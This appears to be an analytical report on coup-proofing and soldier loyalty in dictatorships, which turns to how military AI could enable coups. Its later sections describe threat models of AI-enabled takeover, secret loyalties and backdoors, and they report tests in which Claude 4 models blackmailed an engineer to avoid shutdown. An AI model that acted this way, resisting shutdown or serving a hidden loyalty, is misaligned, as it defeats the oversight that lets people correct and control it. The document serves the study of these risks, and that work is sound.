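
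The study also concerns terror before the war, but soldiers faced more of it at the front. In August 1941 Stalin's high command threatened to arrest the families of men who surrendered, and in July 1942 it ordered special units to detain or shoot soldiers who retreated. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* says that researchers know surprisingly little about how such wartime violence affects soldiers.

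Nazi propaganda seems to have raised the number of medals soldiers won, while Soviet repression lowered it. This suggests that belief can lead soldiers to take more initiative and that fear discourages it, though the two armies awarded medals differently and there is only one study of each.

Soviet schooling had not made the Red Army reliable by 1941. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes soldiers deserting during the German invasion. Some came from borderlands that Stalin had annexed less than two years before, but others were from older Soviet territory and complained that the Bolsheviks had sucked their blood for twenty-five years. The invasion made it seem that the state might soon be unable to punish anyone. Soldiers had more reason to fight once they learned that the Germans were letting Soviet prisoners starve in enormous numbers.

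### The Chinese army in Korea

China's Communist Party tried to use comradeship and fear to support its doctrine. Alexander George studied its methods for the US Air Force after China entered the Korean War in October 1950, and published his findings in *The Chinese Communist Army in Action* (1967). He drew on about 300 interviews with Chinese prisoners captured between late March and early May 1951. Hsieh's (1967) review called the book the only analysis at the time of the army's political organisation from the inside.

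The army divided each squad into groups of three or four men and tried to put a party member or another reliable soldier in each. The men ate, marched and fought together. They also held meetings in which each man confessed his faults, such as complaining about food or hesitating under fire, and the others criticised him until he promised to improve. The company's political officer, part of the commissar system, gave the lessons, oversaw the groups and heard what was said in them.

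In Shils and Janowitz's theory, comradeship can hold an army together with little help from doctrine. The Chinese method made a soldier's standing among his comrades depend on his showing the right attitude. A man who wavered risked the contempt of the people he relied on to stay alive. He could not safely tell them about his doubts, and he could not keep quiet because the party expected him to speak. *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959), a study for the US Army, explored how soldiers coped with this pressure. A man could learn to make a convincing confession without changing his mind, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

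George thought that the system had served the army well in China's civil war but that hunger, cold and American firepower wore it down in Korea. His evidence has some of the same weaknesses as Shils and Janowitz's, because he too relied on captured men talking to their enemies. The men he interviewed were also captured before the Chinese offensive failed in late May 1951, when American and allied forces took the largest number of Chinese prisoners.

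The prisoners' later fate looks like a much larger test of indoctrination. Of about 21,000 Chinese prisoners, roughly two-thirds refused to go home. *The Hijacked War* describes convoys carrying 14,220 of them out of the demilitarised zone in January 1954, bound for Taiwan, where China's defeated Nationalists had set up their government. The Nationalists' supporters saw the refusals as a rejection of communism.

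The prisoners' choice was not a fair test of communist indoctrination. By common estimates, at least half of them had once served in the Nationalist army. Many had joined the communists only after being captured or after their generals surrendered in 1948 and 1949, so they had received at most two or three years of indoctrination. For these men, going to Taiwan partly meant returning to their old side.

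Pressure inside the camps also distorted the prisoners' choice. American guards let anti-communist prisoners run many of the compounds, and the Americans employed interpreters and teachers from Taiwan. Compound leaders beat men who wanted to go home, tattooed anti-communist slogans on their skin and killed some of them. When American officers asked prisoners about their wishes in April 1952, many had just spent months under this pressure. Communist prisoners also used threats and violence in the compounds they controlled.

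Even a convinced communist had reason to fear going home, because the party regarded surrender as a disgrace. Most of the roughly 7,000 men who did return later suffered for it. The party expelled nearly all the returnees who were members, and many faced persecution in the political campaigns that followed.

The figure of two-thirds therefore doesn't show how many prisoners had stopped believing, or had never believed. Men who insisted on going home from a compound run by anti-communists risked a beating or death, so their choice is stronger evidence of attachment to home, though not necessarily to the party. The prisoners also can't be taken to represent the whole army. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese soldiers fought in Korea without surrendering, and some of them, like some of the prisoners, must have been fighting mainly out of fear or for their comrades.

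### East Germany in 1989

East Germany had much longer to indoctrinate its officers. By 1989 more than nine in ten belonged to the ruling Socialist Unity Party, and most had grown up under its rule. The army had political officers and party organisations at every level, and military education had been compulsory in schools since 1978. Yet the officers made no serious attempt to save the regime when it fell.

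That October, the government sent some soldiers out with batons to support the police, and they did obey. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and members of the factory militias. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. The crowd was much larger than the authorities had expected, and the acting local party leader could not get clear instructions from Berlin. He ordered his forces to hold back.

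A month later a party spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could cross the border immediately. At the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin, Harald Jäger, a Stasi secret police officer who had spent most of his career at the border, repeatedly phoned his superiors as the crowd grew. They gave him no useful orders, and at about half past eleven he opened the gate. The next day the army put units near Berlin on higher alert but stood them down within two days.

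The officers' beliefs are hard to infer from this. Officers practically had to join the party to have a career, so membership had never shown who was sincere. The divided leadership in Berlin never gave the army a clear order to crush the protests, and Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops in East Germany would not rescue the regime. If the leaders had ordered the army to shoot in early October, many units might well have obeyed.

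But the East German officers did not act on their own initiative either, although they had spent years preparing for this danger to socialism. Indoctrination seems to have produced men who would carry out the party's orders but did nothing when those orders stopped. Party officers are not always so passive, since senior Soviet officers joined the August 1991 coup to save their system. In July 1990 East German soldiers swore a new oath under a defence minister who was a pacifist pastor. After reunification in October, several thousand of their officers served, at least for a time, in the West German armed forces, which they had trained to fight.

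### What survives the regime?

Some of what people learn under indoctrination lasts for decades. In 2015 the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared Germans of different ages in surveys from 1996 and 2006. Half a century after the Nazi regime fell, those who had grown up under it were more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The difference was larger in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before the First World War. Indoctrination apparently worked best where it confirmed what families and neighbours already thought.

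The same generation did not stay loyal to the Nazi state. The Nazis had planned a guerrilla movement, the Werewolves, to continue the war behind Allied lines, but it achieved little and soon faded after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Hitler was dead, the Allies occupied the whole country and nobody was left to give orders. People could still hold prejudices against Jews privately, but they no longer had a regime to be loyal to.

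A leader can also use such loyalty to make soldiers give up the cause. Japan had taught its soldiers that surrender was shameful and that they should die for the emperor, and very few let themselves be captured during the war. On the night before Emperor Hirohito's surrender broadcast of 15 August 1945, a group of officers occupied the palace grounds in a failed attempt to prevent it. Within weeks, millions of soldiers laid down their arms on his orders. Fatigue and the hopeless military position made this easier, but many of these men would probably have gone on fighting if he had told them to, so their loyalty to him was real enough.

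A few soldiers never received the order or didn't believe it. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda stayed in the Philippine jungle until 1974, at first with three companions and eventually alone. He saw leaflets and newspapers about the end of the war but took them for enemy tricks. He surrendered only when his former commander flew from Japan and read him an order to stop fighting.

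## What does coup-proofing cost in war?

Several of the methods that keep an army loyal also make it more likely to fight badly. The results of wars are a poor measure of this effect, because money, allies and terrain also help decide who wins. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, therefore asks how much fighting power a state gets out of the men and equipment it has. By that standard, Germany fought well in both world wars even though it lost them, and the Soviet Union fought badly in its victory over Finland in 1939 and 1940.

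### How the methods weaken an army

Talmadge concentrates on promotion, training, command and the flow of information, all of which a modern attack depends on. When an army crosses a defended canal, for example, its artillery has to keep the defenders under cover until the infantry reach the bank, and its engineers have to bridge the water before the tanks arrive. If the artillery stops five minutes early, the defenders can kill the exposed infantry. Units learn this timing by practising together, and they need officers who can change the plan when something goes wrong.

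A ruler who fears a coup has reasons to interfere with all of this. He promotes officers for loyalty and may remove a general who wins too many battles, because soldiers follow successful commanders. He restricts large exercises, since several brigades moving near the capital could be the start of a coup. He makes commanders ask the capital for permission to move, and the enemy has moved by the time he answers. He also forbids neighbouring commanders to talk to each other, so each has to guess where the other's line ends. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, adds that frequent rotation keeps officers from forming ties with their troops, and that palace guards and police forces use up money the regular army needs.

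Even a good general may choose not to use his skill if he fears what will happen to him after dismissal. *Rulers and Generals* describes a ruler who must decide whether to keep a general, knowing whether the battle was won or lost but having little reliable information about local conditions or the general's competence. A general who knows that dismissal means retirement can take a risk that seems sensible under those conditions. An autocrat cannot credibly promise to treat a dismissed general humanely, so his general has more reason to avoid such risks. This may partly explain why democracies tend to win their wars.

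### Why an insecure ruler prefers a mediocre adviser

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed why a ruler might choose a less able subordinate even when he knows the disadvantages. Gehlbach credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, the ruler's enemies may try to recruit his vizier, or closest adviser. An able vizier gives better advice but is also better at judging when he would gain from betraying the ruler.

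Suppose an insecure ruler faces plots that cannot succeed without his adviser's help, and 30 per cent of them would succeed with it. The adviser joins a plot only if he thinks it has a better than even chance of success. An able adviser judges a plot's prospects correctly nine times in ten, so a plot that looks promising to him has a 79 per cent chance of success, and he joins it. A mediocre adviser judges correctly only six times in ten, so a plot that looks promising to him has just a 39 per cent chance, and he stays loyal. Out of 100 plots, the mediocre adviser joins none, while the able one joins 34, of which 27 bring the ruler down.

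Now suppose the ruler is secure, and only 5 per cent of plots would succeed. A plot that looks promising to the able adviser still has only a 32 per cent chance of success. He turns it down, so the ruler can safely hire him over a less able man.

In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates or forecasts. The result could change if the insecure ruler rewarded his able adviser so well that only a chance above 80 per cent would tempt him, because the adviser would then stay loyal. This is close to McMahon and Slantchev's view that a ruler should hire the ablest general and control him by other means. Much depends on whether the ruler can afford the reward and whether the adviser believes he will keep receiving it.

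In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add repression. Jailing and killing opponents makes a ruler safer for the moment, but it also gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty and gets worse advice. They offer this as an explanation of disastrous decisions such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which better-informed subordinates could not prevent.

### Comparing armies across countries

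Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, counted how many attackers died for each defender killed in the battles of those years. The more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each enemy soldier killed.

Their measure of coup-proofing is the effective number of ground forces, which accounts for each force's size. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the state's ground troops. A state with a single army scores 1. Adding a guard that makes up 5 per cent of the troops raises the score to only 1.1, but a guard that makes up 40 per cent raises it to 1.9.

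This measure accounts only for rival forces, so a ruler with a single army gets the lowest score even if he bans exercises and promotes relatives. Talmadge also warns that deaths are an ambiguous measure of performance, because an army that surrenders at once loses few men.

In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) used a new dataset on wartime civil-military relations and found that states that coup-proofed were substantially less likely to win wars against other states. So were states whose armies had a large role at home. Both results held after they adjusted for regime type and material strength. Something else, such as a recent history of upheaval, could still produce both frightened rulers and weak armies.

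Coup-proofing can also keep a state's best troops out of the fighting. Many coup-proofed regimes have a well-armed guard that could fight rebels, but they do not dare send it away from the capital. Powell (2017) tested this on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. Heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when coup risk was high, and made no difference when it was low.

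### One state, two kinds of army

Talmadge's own evidence comes from two wars between fairly evenly matched dictatorships, one between North and South Vietnam and the other between Iran and Iraq. For each war, she first recorded how the leaders handled promotion, training, command and information. She then examined major ground battles in which outside powers did little of the fighting, and judged whether units held together, carried out basic tactics and managed complex operations.

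North and South Vietnam had similar populations and levels of development, and the South had enormous American aid. Both governments interfered constantly in their armies. The North's leaders did so to make the army fight better, promoting officers for performance and insisting on realistic training. The South's leaders mostly did the opposite, except with their 1st Division, which they managed much more like a Northern unit. In the major battles Talmadge studied, that division fought about as well as the North Vietnamese.

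This fits poorly with Huntington's claim that armies fight best when politicians leave them alone, because the party intervened in North Vietnam's army. It also fits poorly with explanations based on culture or regime type, since the 1st Division shared both with the rest of the South's army. But the division was not chosen at random for better treatment. It served in the far north, close to the enemy and hundreds of kilometres from the presidential palace, and it may have had better officers to begin with.

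### Iraq against Iran

When Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in September 1980, his army was much better prepared to prevent a coup than to fight a war. He promoted officers mainly for political loyalty, sometimes punished able ones, limited training, and restricted contact between commanders. Iraq had more and better weapons than Iran and stronger allies, but it could not win.

Iran had about three times as many people as Iraq and wasted its advantages in similar ways. Its regular units still benefited from their training under the shah and fought noticeably better than the revolutionary volunteers in the first battles. But Iran's leaders credited the volunteers and pushed the regulars aside. From about 1982 to 1986, neither army could break the deadlock.

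In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. An Iraqi general later estimated that at least 51,000 Iraqi soldiers died in the fighting there that year. Saddam then began promoting Republican Guard officers on merit, let the Guard train hard and allowed its commanders to communicate, but kept most of the regular army under the old rules. In April 1988 the Guard led the recapture of Faw in about two days, and more quick victories followed before the war ended in August.

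Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that Saddam made the change because he had come to see that if he lost the war, the Iranians or his own frustrated officers might remove him from power. The long war may also have made the change safer, because Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states.

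The Guard's record is good evidence that rules matter, because Saddam, his regime and Iraqi culture stayed the same. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the new rules, because by 1988 Iran was exhausted, and Iraq had a large advantage in tanks and used nerve gas. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, has argued that the Guard succeeded by rehearsing very detailed plans until it could follow them by rote. If so, its officers gained less freedom to use their judgement than Talmadge suggests.

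Pilster and Böhmelt's measure would not capture the improvement. The Guard grew enormously during the war, so Iraq's coup-proofing score would have risen just as its best troops began to fight well. A second army can fight well if the ruler is willing to train it and send it to the front.

### Back to the old rules

After the uprisings of 1991, Saddam told his forces to protect the regime first, prepare for regional enemies second and defend against another American-led attack third. By 2003 he had arranged them in rings around Baghdad, with the regular army outermost and the Republican Guard further in. Only the Special Republican Guard could enter the city, and he denied the army maps of it. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* cites senior Iraqi officers as saying that the Special Republican Guard's commanders owed their jobs to "nepotism, stupidity, and cowardice".

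Saddam's security services stopped units from coordinating their defence plans with neighbouring units. Moving even a small unit in peacetime could require Saddam's approval. Generals stopped meeting socially in case somebody took it for a conspiracy. Shortly before the invasion, Saddam split the country into four regions under trusted party men. In one region, the military adviser coordinating the defence was a former naval officer with no experience of large ground forces.

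Saddam also heard mostly what he wanted to hear. On 30 March 2003, ten days into the war, his secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. American tanks were then about 160 kilometres from Baghdad, refuelling for the final advance, and the city fell on 9 April.

Better rules would not have saved Saddam Hussein in 2003. Iraq's defence minister said afterwards that a real defence could not have stopped the Americans but would have inflicted heavier losses on them. The war with Iran, where the two sides were closer in strength, is therefore better evidence of how much coup-proofing weakens an army.

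### Mosul, June 2014

The United States disbanded Saddam's army and built a new one, but Nuri al-Maliki, who became prime minister in 2006, soon began to coup-proof it. He expanded the interior ministry's forces to offset the army and promoted officers who were personally loyal to him. After the 2010 election he also kept personal control of the defence and interior ministries, and an office on his staff sent orders directly to commanders.

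On 10 June 2014 Islamic State took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from a force many times larger than its own. Sudduth's review cites work that blames Maliki's coup-proofing for damaging morale and making it hard for the different forces to act together. Corruption also did much of the harm. That autumn Maliki's successor announced that the army had been paying 50,000 soldiers who did not exist. Coup-proofing and corruption are related, because a ruler who chooses officers for loyalty has less reason to dismiss them for theft.

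Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service held together much better, although it too answered to the prime minister and was outside the defence ministry. American special forces had trained it for years and insisted on selecting men by ability. It later led much of the fighting to retake Mosul. Like the Republican Guard in 1988, it was a separate force under the ruler's control that trained seriously for battle.

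### Other weapons and other people's armies

Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2015) argue that states compensate for the military weakness coup-proofing causes by seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and by forming alliances, and they found support for this in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001. In one of their examples, Saddam feared that a larger conventional army would endanger him, so he used chemical weapons to strengthen the army he had. Such weapons need far fewer troops than an armoured corps, and their crews cannot easily use them in a coup.

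Some of the estimates are hard to interpret. In one calculation, a state ruled by an ethnic minority has a 98 per cent probability of having nuclear weapons, against 43 per cent for other states. Hardly any states have ever had them, so these figures must describe a hypothetical state with unusually strong reasons to want them, and white-ruled South Africa may account for much of the difference. Records of secret weapons programmes are also unreliable. Peru counts as a state that sought chemical weapons, but the experts Brown and his co-authors consulted could not say whether it had.

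Alliances may be a cause of coup-proofing rather than a result of it. Hillel Frisch, a political scientist, argued earlier that regimes backed by a great power can risk dividing their armies. Both could be true of Syria, which relied on Russia and Iran until they were no longer able or willing to help. Nuclear and chemical weapons are also of little use against rebels who have captured a city full of the ruler's own people.

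### Why rulers accept the cost

A few weeks after Mosul fell, De Bruin defended Maliki's choices as rational. According to Hamilton College's summary, she argued that a coup is much worse for a leader personally than a military defeat, and that the evidence suggests coup-proofing works. She expected the army's problems to outlast Maliki because his successor would face the same choice. The loss of Mosul helped push Maliki out that August, but he then became a vice-president, whereas leaders who fall in coups often go to prison or die.

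Suppose that without coup-proofing a ruler has a 20 per cent chance of falling in a coup over ten years and a 10 per cent chance of losing a war. Coup-proofing cuts the chance of a coup to 8 per cent but raises the chance of defeat to 40 per cent. If only one defeat in five topples the ruler, his total risk of losing power falls from about 22 per cent to 15, even though his army is four times as likely to lose. If every defeat topples him, his risk rises from 28 per cent to 45.

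Coup-proofing may help a ruler survive defeat. Sudduth describes research by Jessica Weeks, who argues that some autocrats face few consequences for losing wars because nobody around them can punish them. The ruler's calculation leaves out the soldiers who die because he would not let them train and the people they fail to defend. Powell (2012) concludes in *Coups and Conflict* that leaders frequently weaken the state to stay in office.

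Republics, like dictators, sometimes choose a weaker army. Powell opens with the United States, which cut its army to 80 privates and their officers soon after winning independence. The privates guarded the stores at Fort Pitt and West Point. Britain, France and Spain held territory nearby, but many American politicians thought a standing army was a greater danger to a republic than those powers were. Unlike Saddam, who wanted to protect himself, they wanted to protect a system of government.

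Coup-proofing worked for Saddam for a long time. He survived eight years of war with Iran and a crushing defeat in Kuwait in 1991, and his security forces put down the uprisings that followed. It failed in 2003 because the American-led invasion aimed to remove him. Even with American tanks inside Iraq, he feared a revolt more than the invasion.

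## What changes when the soldier is a machine?

Saddam Hussein kept much of his army badly trained because he needed soldiers but could not trust them. Military AI might one day free a ruler from this problem. The argument that this would be dangerous has four steps:

1. A ruler needs many people to use force against a population or its institutions.
2. Those people can refuse, stand aside or change sides, so the ruler has to avoid orders that too many of them would reject.
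3. Machines can do their work, and a developer can build the machines to obey.
4. A ruler with enough of these machines can therefore give orders that a human army would not have carried out.

Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, made an early version of this argument in March 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Most writers on these weapons were debating their use in wars between states, but she thought autocrats would want to use them at home. An autocrat has to reward the people who keep him in power and has reason to fear them if he cannot, whereas autonomous weapons need no reward.

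*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which soldiers and police limit what a government can do to its people. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, those forces could overthrow it or let others do so. Units and individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let the state break up a protest before any soldier had to face a crowd.

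### Singular loyalty

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument furthest in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). One of their main worries is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one person or small group over the law and institutions. (A system with a secret loyalty would serve someone without the army's knowledge.) They expect many people to insist that military AI follow the law, but they think a head of state might still get machines that obey him. He is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so the request sounds reasonable. It is also hard to specify in advance what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law, and in a crisis an army may deploy machines before anyone has settled the question.

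In one scenario, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never decide which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when officials bought the robots. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that American law might even permit such an army. The Constitution's framers meant to limit the president's control over the military, but the Constitution has no rule about robot soldiers.

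A developer can also try to build refusal into the machine. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one, "perhaps many", of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

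It is unclear how far this applies to the models armies use. Askell and colleagues wrote the document for Anthropic's "mainline, general-access" models and note that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic said in a 2026 statement that it provides custom models to national security customers. Tech Policy Press questions how the document bears on the reported use of Claude to select targets in the war with Iran.

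The argument therefore depends on a technical claim, that machines can do soldiers' work, and a political one, that rulers can get machines that will not refuse orders.

### How often did soldiers refuse?

*The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* reports that protest campaigns can bring down regimes, but usually only if the military permits it. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer surveyed forty crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mass protests threatened a dictator. In *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), they argue that the type of regime and the army's past human rights abuses largely explain whether soldiers attack the protesters or abandon the ruler.

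Conscience seems to have been only part of the reason. The same researchers studied Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989. According to GIGA, a German research institute, they found that dictators fell when they could not credibly promise commanders rewards or threaten them with severe enough punishment. Soldiers did not always hold back. Burma's army killed large numbers of protesters and took power itself, and in Beijing in 1989 the 38th Group Army set out without its general, who had refused to lead it.

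Human refusal has thus been an unreliable check, but these cases probably understate its value because a ruler who expects his soldiers to refuse may never give the order. A single refusal can also matter greatly. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm, although he could not be certain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war and asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience.

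### How many people would a ruler still need?

Armies have so far automated only part of a soldier's work. Anthropic says American agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several AI-enabled drones that Russia and Ukraine use. It adds that military planners worry about enemies jamming the link between a drone and its operator. That risk gives planners a reason to want drones that can finish a mission alone, and such a drone has no operator who could refuse at the last moment.

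In April 2025 Forethought described existing military AI as designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for obeying the law. In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal*. AI models have improved a great deal since Forethought's analysis, but armies still need people for most of what an infantry battalion does.

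A ruler could benefit long before machines replaced everyone. A reader of Roff's article pointed out that riot-control robots might need human operators, but fewer than the police they replaced. The operators could work in a few buildings, where digital records would show what each one did. A small number of armed loyalists could guard many unarmed operators there.

Replacing soldiers with machines would ease the shortage of trusted men that Quinlivan described. In his account, a community of more than 70,000 could fill only one division's lower ranks. If one operator could supervise 20 machines that each did a soldier's work, the ruler would need 500 operators instead of 10,000 soldiers, and a community of about 3,500 could supply them. Saddam's home town was too small to fill the Republican Guard, but it might have been big enough to supply the operators.

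Machines also need fuel, ammunition, spare parts and working networks. The people who provide these can strike or sabotage the equipment, but this usually takes time to have an effect, whereas a soldier's refusal to shoot matters at once. A drone serviced last week will still fly after its mechanic walks out. Mechanics may therefore be able to undermine a dictatorship over several months, but they may be too slow to stop a coup, which can be over in a night. Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually do these jobs too, which would make strikes far less effective.

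### No career, family or faction

Rulers have controlled officers through their pay, their careers, their relatives and their fear of punishment. A machine has no career to protect and no relatives for the police to arrest. Niger's presidential guard may have overthrown President Bazoum because its commander feared dismissal, a motive that machines guarding the palace would not have had.

But soldiers' private interests can also restrain them. A soldier may have relatives among the protesters or fear standing trial if the regime falls, and neither applies to a machine. Nor can the regime's opponents win a machine over by offering amnesty, which Quinlivan hoped would work on Saddam's supporters.

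Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems do not build their own power bases or defy authority out of personal conviction, as long as people succeed in controlling them. Forethought warns that if training goes wrong unnoticed, an AI system could help someone stage a coup and later take power from that person.

Developers can also run a model through the same staged coup ten thousand times, changing one detail each time and erasing its memory between trials. No ruler could test an officer this way, because the officer would remember the earlier trials and soon become suspicious. If the model obeys an illegal order, the developers can retrain it and install the new version on every machine. Stalin lost experienced commanders when he purged them, but retraining can change one kind of behaviour while leaving most of a model's skill intact.

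The same access would let a ruler remove a model's refusals. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift the guardrails for ordinary users in their unclassified work with the Pentagon. An army can have good reasons to want this, since its planners have to ask about weapons. But it means a government can change what a model refuses to do by negotiating with its supplier, which it can't do with human soldiers' scruples.

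### Ten battalions or ten copies

Suppose a coup needs at least six of the ten battalions near the capital, and each battalion decides independently, with a 30 per cent chance of joining. The coup then succeeds about 4.7 per cent of the time. If all ten run copies of one model that respond alike to the same order, they all join or none do, and the coup succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

| Chance that each battalion joins | Coup succeeds with ten independent battalions | Coup succeeds with ten copies of one model |
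|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 time in 5 billion | 1% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 30% |
| 70% | 85% | 70% |

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which makes a coup more likely to succeed when each battalion would probably refuse to join, and less likely when each would probably join. If a country's soldiers are mostly loyal to its constitution, replacing them with a model that refuses 99 times in 100 could therefore make a successful coup much more likely. Askell and colleagues similarly write that because many people may send Claude the same message, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

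Ten copies of a model would not always behave identically, since they would operate on different streets and receive different reports. But different models can also fail together. Forethought points out that if one developer's AI designed most military systems in a hurry, those systems might share software flaws that could let an attacker seize or disable many of them at once.

Real battalions do not decide independently either, because each officer tries to guess what the others will do. In the podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how plotters exploit this. They seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Some call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

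Suppose the plotters have a 20 per cent chance of making such a bluff work. If it works, each battalion has an 80 per cent chance of joining, and if it fails, 17.5 per cent. Each battalion's overall chance of joining is still 30 per cent, but the coup now succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. That is closer to the figure for identical copies than to 4.7 per cent, so the simple comparison exaggerates what a country would lose by replacing its soldiers. Machines might also be harder to bluff, unless their developers had trained them to obey whoever seemed to be in charge.

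A coup may not need the support of most of the army. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of the forces could be enough if they were loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing. If ten battalions decide independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of joining, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one joins. If all ten are copies of the same AI and make the same choice, the chance is still 30 per cent. Many independent units therefore protect a government only if some of them will fight the ones that rebel.

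### Who would guard the machines?

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still has to trust the people who train, update and command them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who uses a totally loyal automated army to crush uprisings, but also warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. Insiders could insert instructions or backdoors into the machines, and outsiders could hack them. The threat could come from a foreign enemy, the company that built the army or people already in power.

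In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general is dangerous because he knows more than the ruler about the outside threat. A developer of military AI would know more than the ruler about the army itself. The ruler might have only a few hundred engineers to watch instead of 100,000 soldiers, but an engineer who could alter an update might bring over the whole army, while a disloyal colonel usually brings one regiment. Informers would be of little use against an engineer who could do this without recruiting anybody.

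Human commanders could also become more dangerous. A general who controls the machines directly no longer has to persuade his colonels to join him.

Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. He explains that manufacturers have needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and that several competing suppliers would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and perhaps only one to three companies would have the most powerful AI.

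Suppliers already have some influence over how armies use AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to give up its own restrictions. A Pentagon spokesman said no company would dictate terms to the Pentagon, and officials labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* infers from this pressure that the government relied on the company's models and could not easily replace them. Openly insisting on contract terms is far from seizing power, but the government still had to bargain with a supplier over what its military could do.

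### Can a machine be loyal?

Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He says these states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate. The state cannot frighten or imprison an AI agent, and the agent might copy itself or move elsewhere.

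A ruler may not care whether a machine's loyalty is sincere, since simulated loyalty would serve him well if it never failed in a crisis. He also doesn't need to punish a machine if his engineers can shut it down or retrain it. Veitch is more persuasive when he warns that autonomous systems may develop in unpredictable ways, though he offers little evidence that training cannot prevent this. A ruler could find it hard to know beforehand whether training had worked, because an uprising might be the first real test.

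The objection applies equally to machines meant to defend a constitution. If a machine cannot be loyal to a dictator, it cannot be loyal to the law either, and citizens would have to hope that its training had worked.

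## Can loyalty be trained into a model, and a hidden loyalty found?

Developers can train a model only on situations they have thought of, and a coup may not resemble any of them. They therefore depend on the model to generalise, or apply what it has learned to cases it was not trained on. In 2026 researchers reported mixed results on how well values generalise.

### Do taught values carry over?

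In fictional tests where an AI worked for an organisation, some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer after learning from emails that he was about to shut the AI down and was having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame this mainly on a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the tests the model acted alone and had tools. They think it fell back on what it had absorbed in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

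They then tried several sets of training examples on one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows its average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads.

| What the training examples show | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | None | 22% |
| The AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
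| The AI resists and explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect unless they also included good reasons for it. The quality of the reasons mattered too. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, misbehaviour in the last row rose to 19 per cent.

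The methods differed more in a broader automated audit. The model trained to give advice did best, while training on temptations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way. Training on a test can therefore make it a poor measure of behaviour, because the score improves much more than the behaviour does.

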